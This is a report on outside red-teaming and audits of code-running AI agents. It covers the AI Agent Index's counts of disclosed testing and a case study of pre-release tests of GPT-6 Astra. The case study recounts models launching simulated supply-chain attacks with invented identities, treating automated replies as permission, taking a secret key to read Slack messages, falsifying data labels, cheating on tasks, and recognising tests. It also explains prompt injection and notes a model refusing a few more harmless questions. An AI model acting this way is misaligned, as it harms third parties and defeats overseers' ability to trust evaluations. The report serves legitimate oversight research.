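# Independent red-teaming and external audits before the release of AI agents that can run code

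## Agents that run code, and what counts as an outside test or audit

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools, with limited human involvement. Many agents can run programs or terminal commands, and they can usually read and write files too. Programmers use such agents to write and repair software, and they are also built into products that operate a web browser or a whole desktop. Because these agents act on real machines, a mistake or a successful attack can delete data, leak passwords or reach other people's systems before anyone notices. Developers run their own tests for such failures. Independent red-teaming and external audits let people outside the company check for them too, and range from a few days of attempted break-ins to months of examining the company's records.

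### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to fix a report page that leaves out the last day of each month. The agent consists of a model, which takes in and produces text but cannot run anything by itself, and a scaffold, the software (tools, memory, permissions, prompts) that turns the model into an agent. The scaffold sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools, such as "open a file", "edit a file" and "run a command". The model outputs a request to open the file that handles dates, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. In later rounds, the scaffold runs the project's tests at the model's request, returns an error message, makes the edit the model specifies and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass and the model produces a closing message.

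Permissions determine which of these requests the scaffold carries out immediately and which wait for a person's approval. A cautious setting might allow edits inside the project folder but require approval before the agent installs software or contacts the internet. A sandbox adds a second barrier, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. For this job, it might contain a copy of the repository (the project's code and its history) but no live passwords.

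The job can go wrong in at least four ways. First, the programmer may make a harmful request, such as for a program that copies customers' passwords, and the agent may comply. Second, even if the programmer is honest, an attacker may use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a comment in a code file, so that the agent obeys the attacker. This can work because the model receives the programmer's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no hard boundary between orders and data. Third, the agent may exceed its authorised scope without any attacker. If its task is to make the tests pass, it may delete the failing test, or find a password in a settings file and use it to alter the live database. Fourth, the sandbox itself may fail, for instance because someone left a network route open, so that a command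 meant for the sandbox runs on a real machine.

A test of the model alone mainly shows how it handles harmful requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside a scaffold that chains many tool calls. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt changes the risk even though the model stays the same. A finding about an agent therefore means little unless the tester states which scaffold, permissions and sandbox the agent had during the test.

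### Seven kinds of check

The checks that people tend to lump together differ in who does the work, what access they get, what criteria apply, and who may publish the result. In the table, an API is the channel through which outside software sends queries to a model. The entries describe the usual case, but contracts vary.

| Check | Who does it | Access | Criteria | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
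| Red-teaming | The developer's staff or outsiders | Usually the system with its safeguards on | None fixed; the aim is to make the system fail | The developer; outsiders if their contract allows |
| External evaluation | Evaluation groups, academics, government institutes | Mostly an API; sometimes early versions or versions with fewer safeguards | The evaluator's own methods | The evaluator, often only with the developer's approval |
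| Verification | Anyone with the relevant evidence | The tests or records behind one claim | The claim itself | Depends on the contract |
| Audit | A qualified outside body | Non-public information about systems and the company | Company policy, law or best practice | The auditor, with a redacted version for the public |
| Penetration test | Security specialists with the owner's permission | Networks and applications, within agreed rules | Agreed attack goals and professional testing guides | Normally the client |
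| Bug bounty | Any researcher who accepts the terms | Usually the public product | The programme's list of eligible flaws | Depends on the terms, often after a repair |
| Security certificate | An accredited assessor | Security controls and their records | A written norm such as ISO 27001 | The company; the full report often stays private |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses. A developer's employees can red-team their own product, so the term does not imply independence. An external evaluation is a test of a model's or agent's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by people who do not work for its developer, and it may or may not include red-teaming. Industry documents differ on whether third-party assessment includes red-teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts third-party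 assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of method, and probing by subject experts, and treats red-teaming as a separate activity that stress-tests particular safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, includes adversarial testing in third-party assessment. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label in a system card (a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or agent) until the four questions are answered.

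Verification is narrower and means checking whether one specific claim is true. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions for misuse to estimate the worst case. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing those methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed part of the process on their advice and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concedes that reviewing methods alone cannot catch errors in how the developer ran its tests, or problems that appear only at run time. This gap is serious for an agent, because a leaking sandbox is a run-time problem.

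In an audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An audit can include evaluations and verification, but it also examines the company's decisions, including who approved the release and on what evidence. In a related arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to staff, code or internal systems.

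The three checks from ordinary computer security are older and better organised. Penetration testers behave like real attackers, combine small weaknesses and give the client a ranked list of repairs. Brundage and colleagues note that an easy break-in proves that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt does not prove that a better-funded attacker would also fail. The same is true of red-teaming an agent. Several leading developers hold conventional security certificates or the similar SOC 2 report. These cover matters such as who can access customer data, but not whether a coding agent will follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a file.

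Assessors have less independence when they publish their findings. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with assessors, and one requires its written approval before any publication. The same excerpt treats as confidential whatever an assessor produced with a model that OpenAI has not released "to the general public" by the proposed publication date. Findings about a model that only employees or chosen customers use would therefore stay private unless OpenAI agreed otherwise, although another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, points to several reports that assessors have published, and states that payment never depends on results. Brundage and colleagues think the payment rule is necessary but too weak, since an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract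 or the next round of access.

Few developers have shown even this much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. Its caution about missing records also applies to agents, since a test that the documents don't mention may still have taken place.

Shared rules for evaluators are recent. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that prescribed standards for third-party assessment "do not exist at this time". That December, the AI Evaluator Forum, a new association of evaluation groups, issued AEF-1, a first set of minimum conditions that requires evaluators, among other things, to disclose conflicts of interest.

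### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit justifies. The scale is a proposal by people who want more auditing, not a regulator's standard. It is meant for "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. The paper has more than forty authors, some of them from organisations that evaluate AI professionally. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his own institute's purpose is to promote such audits, and that it plans pilots but does not aim to become the auditor.

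An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system over a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions through an API, read the model's intermediate reasoning (its chain-of-thought), switch safety filters on and off, see a small amount of internal documentation and interview key staff. They can find dangerous capabilities that ordinary test methods reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would miss undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment. With the bug-fixing agent, they could plant hostile comments in a test repository and count how often the agent obeys them, but they could not establish that the company's own engineers run the agent with the same permissions.

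An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months at least and also covers company practice. Auditors get a partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of earlier incidents and release decisions. They also interview staff in several departments, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers receive. The audit exposes carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it can miss problems outside the sample and long-running concealment.

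An audit at AAL-3 (high assurance) lasts years. Auditors have complete access to the models, may examine any system, process or decision, and follow training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company must pay them. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment, but not a conspiracy among several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4, very high assurance, assumes that the company will cheat wherever it can. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, make unannounced inspections, check the hardware and rely on logs that reveal tampering. This level is modeled on arms control and is intended for uses such as confirming that the United States and China both keep to a safety agreement.

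Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likened AAL-1 to the external evaluations that laboratories already use, but the paper calls this level "the peak of current practices". According to the paper, most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, and few see a model's chain-of-thought, which the AAL-1 list includes. A typical external evaluation would therefore fall short of even this lowest level. The paper lists METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first examples that reach AAL-1. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit.

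They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as any that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they label these figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought companies could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year with investment, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the most expansive its authors know of in the literature.

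The Frontier Model Forum would leave more to the developer. In its account, companies decide when outside assessment happens and how thorough it is, based on risk. For a model far from any danger threshold, a targeted confirmation of internal tests may be enough. The disagreement is over who decides whether a model is far from the threshold. If the developer decides this using its own tests, an error in those tests can also prevent the outside check that might have found the error.

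Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that merely integrate someone else's model, but their glossary lists building an agentic scaffold as a way to significantly extend a model's capabilities. This makes it unclear whether they would exclude a start-up that builds an agent by wrapping a bought-in model in its own tools. They add that an audit of such a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited.

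### "Before deployment" and "standard"

Developers deploy agents in stages. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often comes before any public release. A limited release to chosen customers or partners may follow, and then a release to anyone who signs up. If employees use an agent from March, selected customers from May and the public from July, an outside test in June comes before the public release but after the first two stages. Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment, while the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's contracts depends on release to the general public, so two careful writers could disagree about whether the same test came before deployment.

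The gap matters more for agents that run code than for chatbots, because internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. By then, employees may have been running the agent on company systems for some time. Developers also often change an agent after launch, and a test of July's version is little evidence of how October's will behave if the tools have changed.

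"Standard" is just as ambiguous, even leaving aside the written standards that auditors check against. Calling outside testing standard can mean that a rule requires it. Whether one does depends on the jurisdiction, but self-assessment is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice of the two.

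The field broadly expects outside testing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Companies endorse outside testing but keep discretion over when to use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework that OpenAI then had in force. Under that framework, the company would bring in third parties if it judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

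The word can also mean that most developers do it. Brundage and colleagues described participation at the start of 2026 as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, but they were writing about frontier models. Many agents come from companies that don't train frontier models, and the only way to find out how common the practice is among those companies is to check each product and count.

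## The AI Agent Index: how often outside testing is reported

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 prominent agents for 45 items of information about each, including testing by outsiders. They found nothing about outside testing for 23 of the agents. They name three that have documented outside testing: Anthropic's chat assistant Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The paper doesn't explain the remaining four. If only the three named agents are counted, 10% of the 30 have reported outside testing, and adding the other four raises the figure to 23%.

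### How the team chose and checked the agents

The team gathered 95 candidates by putting research questions to three AI chatbots and comparing the answers with existing lists. To count as an agent, a candidate had to carry out most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer, and handle more than one narrow kind of work. It also had to be prominent, meaning that its name drew at least 10,000 searches, its code had at least 20,000 stars on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), its developer was worth $1 billion or more, or its developer belonged to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Finally, the public had to be able to use it off the shelf for general-purpose tasks.

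The AI Agent Index covers 30 products: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 enterprise products for automating business workflows. Its website lists 22 developers, including OpenAI with five products, Google with three, and Anthropic and the search company Perplexity with two each.

Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields, and a second author reviewed every entry. They relied on public material (documentation, websites, demos, papers and policies) as it stood on 31 December 2025. Where they could, they opened accounts and explored the products, but they did not test them. "None found" means that they found no public information, whereas "None" means that they confirmed an absence. The entry for *AI Agents*, a product of the business-software company ServiceNow, lists "None found" for sandboxing, risk evaluation, internal safety results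 and third-party testing.

On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries, explained what "None found" meant, and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. This silence is hard to interpret, partly because the response period included the year-end holidays. A company with a favourable outside report that was already public could easily have pointed to it, so the lack of replies is weak evidence that few such reports existed. It is hardly any evidence about private tests, since a company that wanted to keep a test private would also have stayed silent.

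### The gaps in the safety fields

Eight of the Index's 45 fields for each agent concern safety. The team found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents (56%). The share of fields with no information was much lower across the whole Index, at 227 of 1,350 (17%). Companies readily describe their agents' capabilities and prices.

Safety information is missing most often in the categories where agents have the most autonomy. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from L1, where the user directs every step, to L5, where the user can only watch. Chat agents mostly work at L1 to L3 and lack 44% of their safety information. Browser agents work at L4 or L5 and lack 60%. Enterprise agents, which often run at L3 to L5 once a business has set them up, lack 66%. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy",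 and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13.

For 25 of the 30 agents, companies have published no internal safety results either. Other forms of outside scrutiny are more common. Eighteen agents have a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws, and only five have no documented compliance with a standard such as SOC 2. The team deliberately excluded general compliance audits from the third-party testing field. If they had counted compliance certificates as outside tests, most agents would have been recorded as having been tested.

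The AI Agent Index counts four agents with agent-specific system cards, but this widely circulated figure could be as low as two, depending on how strictly "agent-specific" is defined. The four are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. However, a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Claude Code's entry refers readers to the card for a model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the 30 agents on the website.

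Some other totals changed between versions. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents, while the revised paper gives 227 empty fields and eight such agents. The figures for missing third-party testing (23) and missing internal results (25) are the same in both documents.

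### The four unexplained agents

Claude Code is almost certainly one of the four. Staufer and colleagues write that it was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, so it cannot be among the 23 with nothing on outside testing, and it is not on their list of three either. Under third-party testing, its entry in the AI Agent Index cites the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use, a set of attacks from the AI security company Gray Swan. The results appear in the system card for Opus 4.5. The attacks came from outside, but the cited results are for the model rather than the agent. Under the team's instructions, an evaluation of a model alone does not count as an evaluation of an agent unless someone puts it properly in context. This may be why they left Claude Code off their list of three, though they don't say so.

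The second is probably Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot. The paper reports that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, but that HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Because a test was reported, "None found" would not fit, but the authors may have thought there was too little information to call the testing documented. The paper does not name the other two agents.

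The public result for Claude Code concerns only its underlying model. Outsiders examined the Breeze product itself, but their findings are not public. A customer therefore cannot learn from the Index whether outsiders managed to subvert either agent before its release. For this reason, it seems fairer to report three agents with documented outside testing and four with partial evidence of it than to combine them into seven.

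The result is similar when counted by developer. The three agents with documented testing come from two of the 22 developers (9%), Anthropic and OpenAI, which both train frontier models. Counting HubSpot would raise the number to three, and the two unnamed agents could add at most two more. That leaves at least 17 developers with no public information about outside testing of any of their agents in the Index.

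### Agents that run code or terminal commands

The paper reports that four of the 30 agents edit files and run terminal commands, but it does not list them. Three are easy to identify from their descriptions as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI (command-line interface). The fourth may be ChatGPT Agent, which has a terminal inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts with restricted network access. Other agents may run code on their developers' servers without giving users a terminal, so the total number that can run code could be more than four.

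Among these four, Codex has a documented outside test and Claude Code has the Gray Swan benchmark. Gemini CLI and ChatGPT Agent are not on the list of three, although either could be one of the two agents that the paper does not name. The count is one of four if only documented tests of the agent qualify, and two if the benchmark also qualifies. It could reach four only if the two unnamed agents were Gemini CLI and ChatGPT Agent. Four cases are too few for a meaningful percentage, but clear outside testing is not universal even among these products, which come from three of the best-funded AI developers.

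An entry in the AI Agent Index can report outside testing and still leave much unanswered, as the *Codex* entry does. According to the entry, Codex reads, changes and runs code on the user's machine. It starts in read-only mode and asks for approval before every edit or command. Once the user marks a folder as trusted, Codex can write there freely and asks only when it needs to leave the folder or rerun something outside its sandbox. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI systems, did the outside testing, which covered finding and exploiting software flaws, simulated attacks on networks, and evasion.

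All three concern what Codex could do to somebody else's computer, so they help to answer whether a criminal could use it to attack others. A programmer who opens a stranger's repository and marks it as trusted has more to fear from prompt injection, and the entry names no outside test of that. It lists data destruction among the risks that OpenAI's documents cover, but does not attribute that work to Irregular. The entry gives May 2025 as the release date of Codex but does not date Irregular's tests, so it does not show whether they took place before or after the release.

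### Coding-only tools

The AI Agent Index omits some of the best-known agents that run code because Staufer and colleagues excluded products made for one domain. They give GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as an example of a tool that is too narrow. They kept Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because it can do general work by writing and running code. The distinction is slight, since almost any coding tool with a terminal can also rename photos or send a file to a server.

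The list of 95 candidates also includes Cursor (Anysphere), Devin (Cognition), Windsurf, Replit Agent, Cline and Google's Jules. None of them is among the final 30, and the paper does not give a separate reason for each. Their absence is not evidence of whether their makers commission or publish outside tests. The Index does cover Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, but a finding about it would not apply to GitHub Copilot. Similarly, a test of the GPT or Claude model inside a coding tool would not show whether outsiders had tested the tool itself.

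This exclusion of specialised products is reasonable for an index meant to cover the agents with the broadest impact, but it weakens the Index as evidence about code execution. It removes many of the products a researcher would most want to check when studying how often outsiders test agents that can damage a machine.

### Why the first edition does not give a trend

The first edition of the Index covered coding tools better. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) described 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, of which 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use. Public information on external safety evaluations was available for six of the 67 systems (9%), and on internal ones for five. Thirteen had a published safety policy, while 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code. Most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety tests came from a few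 large companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The two editions differ too much to show whether outside testing became more common. Compared with the first edition's 9%, the rate would appear unchanged after a year if the second edition's figure is taken as three agents out of 30, and would appear to have more than doubled if it is taken as seven out of 30.

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
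|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Agents | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per agent | 33 | 45 |
| Academic projects | 18 | None |
| Coding specialists | Admitted if open-ended | Excluded |
| Announced but unreleased systems | A few | Excluded |
| Response rate from developers | 36% | 23% |
| Question about outside testing | Who tested, with what access, and what they found | One combined field |
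| Reported outside testing | 6 agents (9%) | 3 agents (10%), or 7 (23%) with fragments |

Counting academic projects can change the result, because university groups seldom have the money or the reason to hire an outside tester for a research prototype. If all six tested systems in the first edition came from companies, the share among company products was 6 of 49, or 12%, higher than the 10% in the second edition. Changing the criteria for inclusion can therefore turn a slight rise into a slight fall, even if no developer does anything differently.

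The second edition also favours prominent products and large developers, who publish more about safety, and that alone should raise its percentage. Staufer and colleagues also changed the questions, keeping only nine fields unaltered and replacing the three questions about outside testing with one. The older edition was more demanding in that respect, because its questions covered what access the testers had and what they concluded. Staufer and colleagues call their work a revision of the first Index rather than a repetition. They note that in both editions developers published far less about safety than about capabilities. Measuring a trend would require asking the same question about the same products in successive years.

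### Published tests and actual tests

The Index's main limitation is that it measures only what companies publish. The authors say they may have missed internal evaluations and risk management. They may also have missed outside work done under confidentiality clauses like those in OpenAI's contracts, as well as reports in languages other than English and Mandarin, the only two they read. Apart from errors in the entries, their 23 agents without information are therefore an upper limit on the number that outsiders never tested, and the data don't show how far below that limit the true number lies.

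The Index may also overstate how much testing took place before release. The combined field sets no minimum for the testers' independence, their access or the length of their work, and it does not record whether they finished before release. A week of testing through an ordinary customer account would count the same as a long investigation with access to internal documents. For some of the three agents with documented testing, that testing may have been shallow or unfinished at release, so the Index should not be cited as a count of pre-release testing.

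The Index arguably undercounts outside testing by design, because the team looked for evidence about each agent and set aside evidence about the model inside it. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and outsiders have tested some of those models. Staufer and colleagues write that this dependence on a few models may make evaluators' work easier, but they warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and the customer decides which actions need approval, so each can change the risk without seeing the whole system.

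The objection is strongest for harmful requests, which a test of the model can cover. It fails for leaking sandboxes and careless permissions, which are among the most damaging faults in an agent that runs code, so the team was right to ask for evidence about the agent itself. But they applied this rule unevenly. Claude Code's entry, for example, includes a model benchmark.

The sample is also small compared with the market. One directory the team consulted lists more than 600 agents and similar products. Reported safety testing comes mostly from large developers, so a wider sample would probably show a lower share. The authors caution only that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

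All these figures describe the end of 2025. The paper appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with the same cut-off date. On 26 August 2026, the AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also track openness, but they compare the companies that build models, so a better score in either would not show that outsiders had tested a particular agent. For agents released in 2026, the evidence has to come from the record of each launch.

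## GPT-6 Astra: what outside testers did before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model powers agents that run code, including Codex. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by five named outside organisations and four unnamed private firms. The number of testers makes Astra a good case for studying what outside testing can establish and change at a developer that invites it.

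| Tester | Question | Version and access | Time allowed | Results appear in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute | Does Astra attack targets outside its task, sabotage safety research, or have abilities that could help it avoid monitoring? | Pre-release version with readable chain-of-thought; cyber classifiers off in the attack test | "Limited"; length not stated | System card; AISI's post of 28 September |
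| Irregular | Can Astra break into real software and carry out long attacks? | Sandboxes without internet access; safeguard settings not stated | Not stated | System card; Irregular's own report |
| Apollo Research | Does Astra deceive people or sabotage work? | Near-final version with readable chain-of-thought | Three days, two of them with fast access | System card |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Can Astra help with dangerous biology, and do the safeguards refuse? | Versions with and without safeguards | Not stated | System card |
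| Gray Swan | Can planted instructions hijack Astra? | Version with safeguards on | Not stated | System card |
| Four unnamed red-teaming firms | Can users get around the safeguards? | A test channel that showed which safeguard had blocked an attempt | Not stated | System card |

Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. With the classifiers off, testers learn what the model can do or tends to do, but not how often the finished product would stop the model from doing it. METR tested the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, but is not among the testers named in the main part of the GPT-6 Astra card.

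### Breaking into real software

Irregular examined whether Astra could attack other people's systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives most weight to FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a security objective and checks whether the model has reached it. It does not plant flaws or suggest how to reach the objective.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, "Elite". Astra also found several zero-days, which are flaws that a product's makers do not yet know about, including one in a widely used database and one in a browser. Irregular notes that the browser's own sandbox was switched off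 in its test, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over a browser in normal use. In a separate set of ten multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

The Critical rating depends on what a model can do to hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The evidence for the rating seems to have come mostly from OpenAI's own experts. Under their supervision, Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has not named the products because the flaws may still be open. To its credit, OpenAI rated its model as more dangerous than the outside results alone required, but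 readers have to trust its account of the decisive tests.

Outside evidence of how Astra performs against hardened networks came three months after its release. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed Astra runs.

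AISI attached serious caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no human team was defending the network, and a router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Still, anyone relying only on outside testers' September results would probably have underestimated Astra.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

Before the release, AISI had looked at a different danger, which was that an agent stuck on a hard task might attack something outside that task. Its simulation gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left an internet connection on. Other language models wrote the replies to Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach any real system. (AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access, as OpenAI has described, and AISI found two unsanctioned actions in one of the 35 runs.)

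In some simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other programs depend on. It invented identities to deceive open-source developers and made honest contributions first to win their trust.

The system card reports that this happened in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. A sample here seems to mean one run of the simulation rather than a separate challenge. The instructions for these runs did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled out using the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

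The second figure, 29.2%, is the share of runs in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack. AISI published these later results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both older models.

The two figures are very unlikely to describe the same runs. The second counts completed attacks, which should be no more common than malicious actions of any kind, yet it is more than twice the first. Also, no whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, and the later figure may come from those. That figure is better for comparing models, while the drop from 60 to 2 is better evidence of how instructions affect behaviour. The drop suggests that a clear statement of scope prevents most malicious actions,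 but not all.

Astra often requested permission before attacking. According to Help Net Security, it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This matters for coding agents left running overnight, which may receive only automatic replies.

The system card does not compare Astra with older models on this test. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". AISI's figures, 25 days later, suggested that Astra was less well aligned than Sol on this kind of behaviour.

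OpenAI had evidence for its claim from one of its own tests, in which agents working on nearly impossible hacking exercises had the chance to break into a decoy service that was not their target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this pattern fits a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which training removes particular failures but leaves the underlying problem. OpenAI disputes part of this, writing in a revision of 9 September that it had not built training environments specifically to target the decoy test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also added a warning that a test without failures does not establish that a model will behave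 reliably elsewhere.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The 29.2% counts completed attacks, so a more capable model could score higher without being more willing to attack. Astra may also have attacked because it thought the setting was fake, since it often considered that possibility in its chain-of-thought and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. AISI accepts that this would make its evidence notably weaker. But it also points to earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their scope, so an agent that attacks only what it believes to be fake can still be dangerous.

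### When the model knows it is being tested

Apollo Research placed Astra in six simulated environments that gave it opportunities to deceive or sabotage. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%).

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and the model often showed awareness of being evaluated. This awareness appeared in Astra's chain-of-thought in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison because it had no access to the chain-of-thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the more natural choice.

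OpenAI partly avoided the problem of test awareness by replaying 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and having Astra produce the next step. Astra's output explicitly showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's environments. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Outside testers would need OpenAI's records to run such a replay, and none of the outside tests in the card used them.

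Scoring can matter as much as access. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, so a reader who sees only one of the three could badly misjudge the model.

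### Attempts to defeat the safeguards

Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, a risk for which the AI Agent Index's entry for Codex had listed no outside test. It used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is about 3%, so Gray Swan's result is worse for Astra, although the two tests used different attacks. Gray Swan had collected its attacks by April, before Astra existed as a product, so an attacker who adapts to Astra might do better.

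SecureBio tested Astra with and without its safeguards, which helps distinguish the model's abilities from what the product allows. Without the safety classifiers, Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on its tests of practical virology knowledge. With safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused a few more harmless questions, allowing 95.3% of them compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

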